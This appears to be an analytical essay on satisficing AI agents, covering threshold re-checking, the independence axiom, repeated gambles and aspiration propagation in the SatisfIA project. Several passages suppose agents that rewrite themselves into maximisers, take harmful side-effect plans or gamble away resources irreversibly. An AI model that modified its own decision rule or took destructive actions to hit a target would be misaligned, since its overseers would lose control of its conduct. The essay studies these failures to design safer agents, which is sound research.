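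*Defining a limited satisficer* lists properties such an agent should have. Its existence should make little difference to the expected value of many other possible goals, and it should not have large effects on the world for small gains in its own goal. Armstrong also suggests testing whether the agent would use hypothetical destructive powers that require no effort. This would expose an agent that avoids harm only because harm takes effort.

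A commenter on that post proposed combining effort and side effects into a single measure and having the agent consider solutions roughly from lowest to highest. To keep a room at the right brightness, the agent would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. The search ends when a solution meets the threshold, and the ordering makes that solution likely to be harmless.

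Another commenter objected that this assumes interfering with the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes little more effort than making ten paperclips alone, the agent may take whichever plan its search produces first. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wanted to penalise such effects directly. An ordering that counts side effects can answer the objection, but only for the side effects it measures.

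In his own proposal, *Creating a satisficer* (2015), he tries to build the restraint into the agent. One commenter understood the resulting agent as one that would nearly maximise its goal while barely changing the expected value of other goals, and asked whether maximising under that constraint would be safe.

### Armstrong's argument that the behaviour is undefined

Armstrong argued in March 2015 that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. Its goal also allows it to turn itself into a maximiser that presses the button, or to send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. A satisficer won't necessarily do the minimum required, as people imagine, because "minimum" has no meaning until someone defines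 it. A designer therefore has to add the desired restraint deliberately.

One reply appeared years earlier, in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A commenter asked how a satisficing agent chooses between two ways of meeting its goal, and suggested that a good enough answer might make the agent safe. Someone else pointed out that a maximiser can face ties too. The response was that ties are much more common for a satisficer, since a maximiser rarely finds several strategies exactly equally good.

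The reply works for the four options after heads. An agent that prefers the highest value keeps its 100 points. So does one that prefers the least effort, if keeping them is easy, or the least change, if keeping them counts as no change. The threshold does not force the agent to waste points, so a designer can prevent the loss without changing t.

In Space Traders, a harder test, the agent has a clear tie-break rule, so its behaviour is fully defined, but it still gives up a certain return to save a little time. Any agent that ranks the passing options only by a second quantity, such as time, effort or impact, can do the same, because it will accept any loss within the slack for the slightest improvement in that quantity.

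A designer can prevent this by making the tie-break rule weigh expected value against the second quantity. In Space Traders, the rule would have to specify how much time an extra percentage point of success is worth. But a rule that specifies the trade-offs among everything that matters is itself a utility function. Another commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suspected this, and thought defining "safe" for a satisficer would probably be as hard as constructing a safe utility function.

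## How re-checking makes the agent miss its own threshold

Before the coin lands, a threshold agent can judge a complete plan, which covers what it will do after heads and after tails. Suppose that after heads it can keep its 100 points or exchange them for D, the even chance of 100 or nothing. After tails it can keep its 40 points or exchange them for C, the 1% chance of 6,000. This gives four possible plans. The last two columns show whether each step passes when the agent applies the threshold of 50 again after the toss.

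| Plan | Value before the toss | Passes before the toss? | Heads step passes afterwards? | Tails step passes afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 after heads, keep 40 after tails | 70 | yes | yes | no |
| Keep 100 after heads, take C after tails | 80 | yes | yes | yes |
| Take D after heads, keep 40 after tails | 45 | no | yes | no |
| Take D after heads, take C after tails | 55 | yes | yes | yes |

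The agent can reverse its earlier judgment whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss it accepts the plan worth 70, which includes keeping 40 after tails, but if the coin lands tails it must give up the 40 for C. Before the toss it also rejects the plan of taking D after heads and keeping 40 after tails, because that plan is worth only (50 + 40)/2 = 45, but if the coin lands heads it may take D.

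The switch to C does no harm by the agent's own standard, since it raises the value of the plan from 70 to 80. Taking D is more dangerous, but the agent still meets its threshold of 50 while C is available. D and C together are worth 55, although they leave the agent with nothing about 75% of the time. Without C, no option meets the threshold after tails. An agent whose fallback rule is to keep what it has then follows the plan worth 45, which it had ruled out. It misses its threshold, although refusing every exchange would have given it a plan worth 70.

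### A required average and a required minimum

The cause is the law of total expectation, by which the value of a plan before the toss is the average of its values in the two branches. Let heads have probability p, and let the agent's choices be worth h after heads and l after tails. Then

E[u] = p × h + (1 − p) × l.

The plan passes if this average is at least t. A re-checking agent looks for at least t in each branch separately. That is a stricter demand after tails, where the plan allowed 40. If the agent cannot meet it there, the same demand is too lax after heads, because a bare 50 leaves nothing to make up for the shortfall. Rearranging the condition p × h + (1 − p) × l ≥ t gives the amount the agent needs after heads:

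h ≥ t + (t − l) × (1 − p)/p.

With a fair coin, t = 50 and l = 40, the agent needs 60 after heads, but the check lets it settle for 50. It has 50 points of slack after heads and can lose only 40 of them, because it needs the other 10 to make up for tails. The agent needs more after heads when heads is less likely, because each heads then has to make up for more tails. If heads had a probability of only 25%, the agent would need 80.

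At worst, the agent gets exactly t after heads, and the plan's expected value falls below t by the probability of tails times the shortfall after tails. In the example, this is ½ × 10 = 5 points. It would be 25 points if the agent got nothing after tails.

Whether the agent misses its threshold depends on its tie-break rule. If it always keeps the 100, the plan is worth 70. If it chooses at random between keeping the 100 and three exchanges worth 50 each, it averages 62.5 after heads and 51.25 overall, which is just enough to meet the threshold. With five such exchanges, it averages about 58.3 after heads and 49.2 overall, which is below the threshold.

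The same problem affects an agent that has to keep an average below a limit. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Haviv published in 1996. With 50% probability, a process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it reaches a point where the agent must choose between two actions. Action a earns $10 per step. Action b earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

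Action b respects the limit and earns more when judged only from the decision point onward. But over the whole process it leads to bad states ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15% of the time, which breaks the 12.5% limit. To stay within 12.5% overall, the agent would have to stay within 5% at the decision point, and only action a does so. Chong and colleagues describe the difference of 7.5 percentage points between 12.5% and 5% as the part of the limit that the agent has already used before reaching the decision point.

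Haviv's example troubled him because it seems to violate Bellman's principle that, when decisions are made in stages, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every later state it can reach. Chong and colleagues reply that the policy does remain optimal at the later state, but for a problem with an adjusted limit. The less likely the agent was to reach that state, the larger the adjustment, as in the formula for h.

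### When the agent cannot miss

If the agent chooses an option that passes in every branch, it cannot miss its original threshold. Let the branches have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let the agent's choices in them be worth v₁, v₂ and so on. Every v is at least t, so

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … ≥ p₁t + p₂t + … = t,

because the probabilities add up to 1.

The result extends to any finite number of checks, and only the last check on each possible path matters. At an intermediate check, the agent may find no option that meets the threshold t and fall back on one that doesn't. As long as the last option it chooses on every path is worth at least t, the average over all paths is also at least t.

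The agent therefore misses its threshold only if, in at least one branch, no option passes or the agent refuses those that do. It must also settle for too little when the news is good. An agent that keeps 100 after heads can keep 40 after tails and still have a plan worth 70. Gambling for resurrection can thus protect the original threshold, provided the gamble really is worth t. After tails, for example, C prevents the miss that D would cause.

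The proof assumes that the agent values its options correctly. If the agent takes D, worth 50, after heads, and the long shot it takes after tails is actually worth 30, the plan is worth (50 + 30)/2 = 40, even though every choice seemed to pass.

### Sally the Satisficer

In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, BruceyB described an agent that foresees this kind of miss. Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down.

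Sally knows that after winning she will accept the nine, because it meets her target. Her expected utility as a satisficer is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, below her target of nine. A maximiser would wait for the ten, giving it an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so before the toss she rewrites herself as a maximiser to meet her target.

She can miss her threshold because no option passes her check if she loses the toss, and she may stop too soon if she wins. By the formula, she needs 9 + (9 − 8) = 10 after winning, but nine is enough to pass her check.

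The example also depends on a tie-break rule that BruceyB doesn't state. Nine and ten both pass after a win, and Sally takes the nine because it comes first. If she chose between them at random, she would average 9.5 after winning and 8.75 overall, which is still below her threshold. If she broke ties by taking the higher value, she would wait for the ten and have no reason to rewrite anything.

Another commenter objected that the example switches between the two kinds of satisficer in Armstrong's post. Type A has a threshold on expected utility, and type B has capped utility. The commenter argued that a type A agent would see the show as worth nine and be content, at least until it lost the toss, while a type B agent would not distinguish nine paperclips from ten, so neither would want to modify itself. On this view, Sally seems to need to modify herself only because she is type A before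 the toss and type B after it.

The objection is right about type B. If Sally's utility is capped at nine, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 whether she takes the nine or waits for the ten, so becoming a paperclip maximiser gains her nothing. The objection is less convincing about type A. The show is worth nine only if Sally will wait for the ten. If she can predict that she will take the nine, the show is worth 8.5 and she is not content. She also doesn't have to turn into type B after winning to take the nine. A type A agent that applies its threshold again will accept a sure nine, since its expected value is nine.

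The objection does show that Sally has to apply her threshold twice. A satisficer that checked only once, before the toss, could accept the plan to wait for the ten and then carry it out.

A later commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* tried to remove the problem by making Sally's utility the expected number of paperclips, capped at nine. The commenter claimed that such an agent would be indifferent between being a satisficer and being a maximiser, but Sally would still prefer to become a maximiser, because before the toss the function gives 8.5 if she will take the nine and 9 if she will wait. Armstrong answered that the proposal was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, but the function caps the average instead of each outcome, so it gives the same nine paperclips a different value before and after the toss.

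### Agents that choose whole plans

BruceyB's example persuaded Armstrong, who added it to his post. Armstrong used the term "timeless satisficer" for a satisficer that chooses a whole policy at the outset and follows it. Since Sally's best policy is the one a maximiser would follow, he concluded more generally that a timeless satisficer would behave as a maximiser in many situations.

An agent doesn't always have to act like a maximiser to reach its threshold. Sally does, because her target of nine is the most she can expect and only one plan reaches it. In the coin example, an agent that applies t = 50 to whole plans accepts those worth 70, 80 and 55 and rejects only the one worth 45, whereas a maximiser accepts only the one worth 80. Someone made this point in reply to Armstrong's argument. When several strategies are above the threshold, the agent can still apply its original tie-break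 rule, so it stays closer to a satisficer than to a pure maximiser.

Instead of rewriting herself as a maximiser, Sally could change a single rule and always refuse the first offer, which also gives her an expected nine. Her threshold gives her no reason to prefer one change to the other. The example shows that a re-checking agent can have a reason to change itself, but not that it must become a maximiser.

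Armstrong gives another reason for that particular change. An agent with limited computing ability may not trust itself to work out every correct strategy in advance, and may become a maximiser as a precaution. The averaging formula supports this reasoning, because a maximiser can find the best plan by taking the best option in each branch separately, while a satisficer has to know what it would get after tails before it can tell whether 50 is enough after heads.

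Choosing whole plans keeps the agent from missing its threshold, but it does not prevent waste or long shots. For example, the plan worth 55 meets the threshold and includes both D and C.

### The independence axiom

Decision theorists would trace both reversals to a violation of the independence axiom, one of four conditions that *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists for an agent's preferences between lotteries. The other three are completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (its preferences don't run in a circle) and continuity (its preferences don't reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly). An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

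Suppose an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y. Independence requires it to also prefer a mixture that yields X with probability q and a third lottery Z otherwise to one that yields Y with probability q and Z otherwise. In symbols, if X ≻ Y, then qX + (1 − q)Z ≻ qY + (1 − q)Z whenever 0 < q < 1.

To apply this to a threshold agent, we assume that it prefers any option that passes to any that fails and is indifferent among those that pass. In this constructed table, each mixture gives its options equal probability, and the threshold t is 50.

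| Option | Alone | Mixed with 100 | Mixed with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 40 | 40, fails | 70, passes | 40, fails |
| D | 50, passes | 75, passes | 45, fails |
| Sure 100 | 100, passes | 100, passes | 70, passes |

The sure 40 fails alone but passes when mixed with 100, so the agent can include it in the plan worth 70. D passes alone but fails when mixed with 40, so the agent does not choose it in a plan that keeps 40 after tails. The agent prefers D to the sure 40 when it compares them alone, but is indifferent between them once it mixes each with 100. It is indifferent between D and the sure 100 when it compares them alone, but prefers the sure 100 once it mixes each with 40.

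The cut-off at t causes these changes. Mixing two lotteries evenly with the same third lottery halves the difference between their expected values but keeps their order, so a maximiser's preference stays the same. A threshold agent prefers one lottery to the other only if t lies between their expected values. Mixing can remove that preference by moving both values to the same side of t, or create one by moving them to opposite sides.

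An agent with capped utility or a probability target does not have this problem, because it maximises the expected value of a fixed function of the outcome and so satisfies independence. For example, an agent with capped utility ranks the 40 above C both before and after the toss. Of the rules compared so far, only the threshold on expected value leads to these reversals.

### Whether the inconsistency is a defect

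The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a common predicament in which each of a person's choices seems to suit their concerns, but the series serves those concerns badly. The cause is often a preference that changes over time, as when people plan to save for retirement but keep spending the money when the time comes. It can also happen with stable preferences, as it does for the threshold agent. D is good enough after heads and the sure 40 is the best available option after tails, but together they miss the target.

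The best-known argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump, a sequence of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs one against agents that violate independence. The agent foresees that it will accept a later trade, dislikes how that trade would change its overall prospects, and pays at the start to avoid it. It could have had the same prospects for free by refusing to pay and then declining the trade.

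His scheme fits the coin example. Suppose C is not available and the agent's tie-break rule makes it take D after heads. Before the toss, someone offers to withdraw D in return for 5 points, due whichever way the coin lands. If the agent pays, it ends with 95 or 35, an expected value of 65, which meets the threshold. If it doesn't pay, it will take D after heads, and its expected value is 45, which doesn't. So it pays, although it could have had 100 or 40 by declining both offers. It would pay up to 20 points, which would lower its expected value to exactly 50.

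This pump relies on the tie-break rule because the agent is indifferent between D and the 100 points. Gustafsson's basic version uses an agent that strictly prefers the later trade and whose preference reverses when the options are mixed. Mixing can turn a threshold agent's strict preference into indifference but never reverses it, because an option that passes the threshold always has a higher expected value than one that fails, and mixing keeps them in that order.

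Gustafsson argues that this is irrational as well, but acknowledges that he needs stronger assumptions. One is that if an agent prefers an option to a slightly worse version of it, the agent must also prefer any chance of the option to the same chance of the worse version. The threshold agent breaks this rule. D is worth 50 and passes, while D with one point deducted from each outcome is worth 49 and fails. Mixed evenly with 100, they are worth 75 and 74.5, and the agent is indifferent between them because both pass. The argument therefore does not show that a threshold agent contradicts itself by its own standards. Its indifference is still a problem for its designer, because the agent may give up a point to anyone who asks.

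The essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends agents that violate independence. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent, meaning that it carries out its plans, and consequentialist, meaning here that its choices depend only on what is still possible. The essay points out that an agent can violate independence and still carry out its plans if it gives up consequentialism, and the money pump then fails.

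Hammond's result implies that a threshold agent cannot both consider only what is still possible and carry out its plans. If it re-checks, it considers only what is still possible and does not stick to its plans. If it chooses whole plans, it can carry them out, but it may have to refuse D after heads because of the 40 points it would have received after tails.

The essay's main reason for allowing violations of independence favours the agent that chooses whole plans. The essay argues that a sensible person judges a gamble together with everything else in the package, and it cites the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain million euros to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, and most of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Independence forbids this combination, but the essay defends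 it as reasonable because only the first choice involves giving up a certainty.

A threshold agent could make the same choices. With t set at €400,000, both options in the first pair pass, and a cautious tie-break rule picks the certain million. In the second pair, the options are worth €500,000 and €110,000, so only the riskier one passes. But the essay's argument doesn't support re-checking, because an agent that judges D without regard to the 40 points in the other branch ignores the rest of the package.

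Refusing D because of tails also has critics. Haviv thought the agent in his example should choose the more profitable action b at the decision point, and he blamed the form of the constraint for ruling it out. Chong and colleagues connect his view to Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen, and they accept that the concern is legitimate.

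Whether the agent is defective depends on what the threshold is for. If the designer wants an average of at least 50 over many tosses, an agent that takes D after heads and keeps 40 after tails is defective, because it averages 45. If the designer only wants an acceptable choice in each situation the agent faces, D is acceptable after heads, and an average of 45 is not a failure. This second reading doesn't excuse a re-checking agent, because it also applied the threshold to the average before the toss.

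Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, finds satisficing hard to justify except as a compromise between the benefits of searching further and the effort it takes. He thinks it suits choosing which decision model to analyse better than choosing what to do within a given model. In the coin example, the agent already knows every option and its value, so it saves no search by accepting 50 when it holds 100. This criticism is weaker when the threshold is meant to restrain the agent. Someone who fears what a maximiser would do may want an AI to stop at "enough" even if searching further takes no effort.

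It is also disputed whether any of this tells us how artificial agents will behave. *Math for AI safety* presents the theorem about the four axioms as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, though it names the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. The argument also needs money pumps to show that an agent loses something by violating an axiom, since the theorem does not show this. Finally, it needs a reason to think that capable AI systems will be immune to money pumps.

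Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that a money-pump argument exists for independence but denies that advanced AI must avoid being exploitable. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and be in a position to make the right offers. Someone with those advantages could often use fraud or threats instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Making a system immune to exploitation may also be computationally intractable, and developers could use the same effort to make the system better at something else. Bales adds that company boards survive fierce competition even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. He concludes that the danger of exploitation will probably push AI systems somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, though not necessarily very close. He is also unsure whether AI systems will modify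 themselves to become less exploitable, as Sally does.

Bales's point about exploiters is weaker against re-checking than against money pumps. The agent with the coin misses its threshold without any adversary, as long as D is available after heads and no option passes the check after tails. Bales recognises that ordinary events can lead an agent through a damaging series of choices, but thinks this justifies only a limited immunity, which is likely to arise naturally. A limited remedy would be enough for the agent with the coin, because a tie-break rule that keeps the 100 after heads avoids the miss, even though the agent's preferences still violate independence.

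## What many checks in a row do to the spread of outcomes

So far the agent has applied its threshold only once after the coin lands. If it keeps checking, each reaction can lead to the other. After a long shot pays off, the agent can waste the gains and then need another long shot to recover.

In a constructed chain of gambles, the threshold is always 50 and the agent starts with 100 points. It accepts D, the even chance of 100 or nothing, whenever it has points, and F, the 1% chance of 5,000, whenever it has none. Both gambles have an expected value of exactly 50, so every choice passes the check.

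Let q be the chance that the agent holds nothing. If it holds something, it loses everything half the time. If it holds nothing, its long shot fails 99% of the time. After the next check, the chance of holding nothing is therefore

next q = 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.99 × q = 0.5 + 0.49q.

| Checks so far | Holds nothing | Holds 100 | Holds 5,000 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
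| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 2 | 74.5% | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3 | 86.5% | 12.75% | 0.745% | 50 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 6.7% | 0.87% | 50 |
| Limit | 98.0% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 50 |

The chance stops rising when the next q equals the current q, at 0.5/0.51, or about 98%. After ten checks it is within a tenth of a percentage point of that limit. The expected value drops from 100 to 50 at the first check, because D loses 50 points on average. It then stays at 50, since the agent always swaps what it has for something worth 50.

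### How the average survives

Agents can have the same expected value of 50 with very different chances of ending up with something and very different amounts when they do. After one check, the whole average comes from agents that hold 100. After four checks, 43 of the 50 points come from the 0.87% of agents that hold 5,000. If 10,000 agents ran the chain for a long time, about 98 would hold 5,000, another 98 would hold 100, and the rest would have nothing.

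The size of the largest prize limits how likely ruin can become. If no outcome exceeds M points, an agent that averages 50 points must end with something at least 50/M of the time. The chance of ruin is therefore at most 99% when M is 5,000 and at most 75% when M is 200. If prizes have no upper limit, the chance of ruin can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

The essay *On expected utility, part 2* builds a similar sequence from fair coin flips. Someone who could save one life for certain trades this for an even chance of saving two. Each time they win, they trade again for an even chance of saving twice as many. No single flip looks reckless, but seven flips leave them with a 0.8% chance of saving 128 lives and otherwise save nobody. The expected number of lives saved is still one.

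The essay uses this sequence to defend choices that will probably fail, such as preferring a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives to saving one life for certain. It also describes an urn of 100 balls, in which drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Moving one person's rescue from ball 1 to ball 2 makes the lottery no better or worse, because each ball is equally likely to be drawn. After enough moves, every ball saves ten people, which is clearly better than saving one.

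The same argument counts against the agent in the chain. Spreading F's 5,000 points evenly over 100 balls gives 50 points for certain, which is less than the 100 the agent started with. The essay defends accepting a probable loss when the possible gain is worth it, but in the chain the agent accepts probable losses and also halves its average.

### Totals and final holdings

The chain looks much less harmful if the agent collects its holding after every check and only the total matters. In the long run, the agent goes through cycles that average 102 checks. It holds nothing for about 100 of them, 5,000 points for one and 100 points for one, which comes to 5,100 points per cycle, or 50 per check. Its average per check does approach the expected value, but it takes about 2,400 checks for the standard error to fall to 10 points, compared with 25 checks if the agent took D every time.

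*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* makes the same point with an AI butler that buys apples for a household that eats 21 a week. Averaging 21 is fine if the apples keep and the weekly totals don't vary too much, because the surpluses and shortfalls will probably cancel out over many weeks. A butler that bought 2,100 apples one week in a hundred and none in the others would also average 21, but its totals would vary too much.

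Some tasks aren't repeated over many weeks. One example in the post is an agent that has to restore the climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by global mean temperature. The agent could get the expected temperature exactly right by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A designer who wants a narrow spread has to require it separately. For the apples, the post suggests requiring a standard deviation of at most 3 and no more than a 5% chance of ending with fewer than 10. In the chain, requiring a 95% chance of at least one point would rule out both D and F.

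Repeated gambles can also have this effect on agents without a threshold. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes a coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Each toss raises expected wealth by 5%, so an expected-value maximiser keeps playing. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but a player with 50 heads has 0.5% of their starting wealth. About 86% of players have less than they started with.

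*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) traces the difference to how gains accumulate. If each round adds a separate gain or loss, a player's average gain over time converges to the expected gain, so the expected value is a good guide for someone who plays long enough. If each round multiplies the player's wealth, most players' wealth stays close to a typical path, and a few atypical players raise the mean.

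The maximiser will probably be ruined, but its average outcome at least rises. A threshold agent that starts with 100 and gets two tails in a row has 36 left. Another toss then has an expected value of only 37.8, which fails the check at t = 50. The agent therefore stops playing this favourable game and looks for a bet with longer odds.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table compares constructed variants of the chain, all starting with 100 points and t = 50.

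| Variant | Holds nothing after 4 checks | Holds nothing in the long run | Long-run expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 92.4% | 98.0% | 50 |
| Keeps whatever passes | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Chooses at random between keeping and D | 67.3% | 96.2% | 98 |
| F replaced by a 10% chance of 500 | 81.2% | 83.3% | 50 |
| No recovery after a loss | 93.8% | 100% | 0 |

The tie-break rule makes the largest difference. The standard satisficer that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi describe sticks with an action once it passes, so a satisficer with 100 points would never enter the cycle. If it started with nothing, it would take F until it won, then keep the 5,000. After 100 checks, it would have a 63% chance of having won and an expected value of about 3,170. The near-certain ruin in the chain therefore requires an agent that gambles after bad news and also gambles away its winnings.

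*Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents that benefit from repeated checks. They try a new strategy at every step until one's reward meets their threshold, then stick with it. When each new strategy's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve, raising the threshold first increases the average reward and then reduces it. Agents that are always satisfied keep their first draw, and agents that are never satisfied keep drawing at random, so both earn the average of the curve. A threshold above that average works best because agents stop searching once a strategy meets it.

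A random tie-break only delays the cycle. If the agent chooses between keeping its points and D with equal probability, it has a 25% chance of losing everything at each check, so its first loss comes after four checks on average instead of two. Its expected value eventually returns to about 98 because it sometimes keeps 5,000 for a while, but it still has nothing 96% of the time.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions can be a useful safety measure, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This argument is reasonable for one choice among many harmless options, but weaker when harmful options are common or the agent chooses many times. They also suggest favouring actions that keep the variance of the total low, such as keeping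 100 over D. They would make these actions more likely but not certain, because they distrust strict optimisation of any safety criterion. If a re-checking agent used this tie-break and still had a 1% chance of picking a ruinous gamble at each check, it would have a 63% chance of picking at least one within 100 checks. This figure does not apply to the paper's own agents, which adjust their targets between steps.

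In the last row of the table, an agent that has lost everything can never gamble again, so no option passes the check after a loss. The chance that the agent still holds something halves with each check, and so does its expected value, which falls from 100 to 50, 25 and 12.5. After ten checks, the expected value is about a tenth of a point.

The average therefore stays at 50 only if the agent always finds another gamble that passes the check after a loss. Ruin is nearly certain because the agent is willing to give up what it has. When the agent can recover, near-certain ruin also depends on prizes being large compared with the threshold, as the variant with a prize of 500 shows.

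### Capability, frequency and irreversibility

These conditions suggest that the cycle could be more dangerous in a capable AI agent. A weak agent that has lost everything may find no gamble worth 50, so it must use its fallback rule. An agent that is better at searching is more likely to find one, and may find many. Suppose it holds 100 and chooses at random among keeping the 100 and taking any of several copies of F. With one copy, it loses everything at the next check about half the time. The chance rises to 89% with nine copies and 98% with 99.

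Turner and Tadepalli prove a related result about option counts in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among the lotteries worth at least t. In their example, Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders. With t = 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 pass. Pac-Man always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and he survives half the time in the other four. Death is never more likely than survival, because Pac-Man survives in two of the three outcomes.

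More generally, if one set of options contains several copies of another, a satisficer tends to favour the larger set under most ways of assigning utilities. The theorem describes a tendency across many utility functions, so it does not show that any particular agent will gamble. It also covers only rules that depend solely on the options' expected utilities. This excludes a rule of keeping what one has, which also depends on which option the agent already holds.

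The chance of holding nothing depends on how many checks the agent has made, not on how much time has passed. An agent that checks once a day takes four days to reach a 92% chance of holding nothing, and one that checks every minute takes four minutes. More frequent checks do not change the 98% limit, but they leave people less time to notice and intervene.

Irreversible actions can turn the original chain into the variant without recovery. An agent that stakes its only factory, or damages something that nobody can restore, may have no way to try again. The Pac-Man example suggests that satisficers will often avoid such dead ends, but only if they choose among whole futures. A re-checking agent that values each gamble by its points alone ignores how many options it will have left.

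Errors and uncounted losses also add up over repeated checks. If F's true chance of winning is 0.5% instead of 1%, the long-run average in the chain falls from 50 to about 25, because the agent spends almost all its time on long shots. If each failed gamble does 30 points of harm to someone else and the agent doesn't count it, the agent eventually does about 29 points of harm per check while its recorded average stays at 50.

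### Short episodes and chosen tie-breaks

One reply is that real tasks may involve too few checks for any of this to matter. The apple-buying butler works in episodes, each of which begins with a task and ends when the butler comes home, a member of the household calls it, or its battery runs out. If every episode starts fresh, bad luck in one does not carry over to the next, and the results can average out. If each episode of the original chain stops after one check, a thousand episodes have an expected total of 50,000 points, with a standard deviation of about 1,600. If each episode runs for many checks and only its final holding counts, the expected total is the same but the standard deviation is about 15,600.

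Short episodes reduce the spread but do not prevent the waste. Half of the one-check episodes still end with nothing, and keeping the 100 every time would have yielded 100,000 points. Starting a new episode also does not undo lasting effects of the previous one, such as money spent or damage done.

The other reply is that designers choose the tie-break and can easily write a rule that keeps whatever passes. This completely resolves the original chain if people write the agent's decision rule by hand. It is less reassuring if the agent learns its rule in training, since the designers may not know which tie-break it has learned. For a similar reason, the project behind *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* assumes that people must hard-code an agent's core decision algorithm, so that they know its principles in advance and can verify its properties. That assumption excludes agents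 that consist of a single large neural network.

Even a hand-written rule to keep any holding that passes the check does not protect an agent whose holding has already failed it. After tails, the agent must still trade its 40 points for C, and if it cannot recover from a loss, that single check will probably ruin it permanently.

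## Update rules that change the target when news arrives

Other repairs change the requirement or when the agent applies it. One of these, giving the agent credit for what it has already collected, makes no difference.

### Subtracting past gains

Suppose an agent collects points over several steps and needs an expected total of at least t. If it has collected c points so far and F stands for the points still to come, the check on the total is

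c + E[F] ≥ t.

The return-to-go is the total still needed, t − c, and some AI systems receive their target in this form. A check that looks only at the future then requires

E[F] ≥ t − c.

This is the first inequality with c moved to the other side, so the two checks accept the same options in every situation. After tails, the agent has 40 points and a return-to-go of 10. Keeping the 40 points adds nothing, so keeping them fails the check. Exchanging them for C, the 1% chance of 6,000, adds 60 − 40 = 20 points on average, so the exchange passes. After heads, the return-to-go is 50 − 100 = −50, so D, the even chance of 100 or nothing, passes even though it loses 50 points on average.

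Subtraction prevents the cruder mistake of forgetting the 40 points and demanding 50 more, but the agent still aims for a total of 50 after both heads and tails. Without C, it cannot reach 50 after tails, and nothing requires it to aim higher after heads. With a carried-over target, the agent revises its target in each branch so that the branch targets average to the original one. For example, totals of 60 after heads and 40 after tails average 50, and the agent can reach both.

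### Aspiration propagation

The most developed method for carrying a target over comes from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. It designs agents whose goals are constraints, which it calls aspirations, instead of quantities to maximise. Dima and colleagues, who include Heitzig, published the general algorithm in 2024 and corrected the paper slightly in February 2025. It can handle several quantities at once. With one quantity and an exact target, the procedure is fairly short:

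1. Before starting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task. For each state s, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still collect, L(s) and H(s). It does the same for each action a in that state, which gives L(s, a) and H(s, a).
2. In each state, the agent has a target e and sets a target for every available action. If e lies within the action's range, the action's target is e. Otherwise it is the nearest end of the range.
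3. The agent picks one action whose target e₁ is at most e and one whose target e₂ is at least e. It takes the second with probability p = (e − e₁)/(e₂ − e₁), which makes the two targets average to e. If both equal e, any probability will do.
4. After acting, the agent sees which state s′ it has reached. If the action's target lay a fraction λ of the way from L(s, a) to H(s, a), the new target lies the same fraction of the way from L(s′) to H(s′).

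The last step preserves the average because rescaling is linear. Let δ be what the agent collects on the way to s′. The action's lowest value L(s, a) is the average of δ + L(s′) over the states it might reach, and H(s, a) is the average of δ + H(s′). The average of δ plus the new target is therefore L(s, a) + λ × (H(s, a) − L(s, a)), which is the action's target.

The agent never subtracts δ explicitly because the ranges already account for it. If the action has only one possible result, the new target is the action's target minus δ, so the method matches return-to-go. The two differ only when the next state is random.

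Repeating this argument backwards from the end of the task proves that the expected total equals the original target exactly. The proof assumes a correct model of the probabilities, a starting target between the lowest and highest achievable values, and a finite task in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Including the time in the state rules out such returns.

An agent could meet the guarantee simply by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising the total for the rest of the task. Aspiration propagation lets it reach the same average through more moderate actions.

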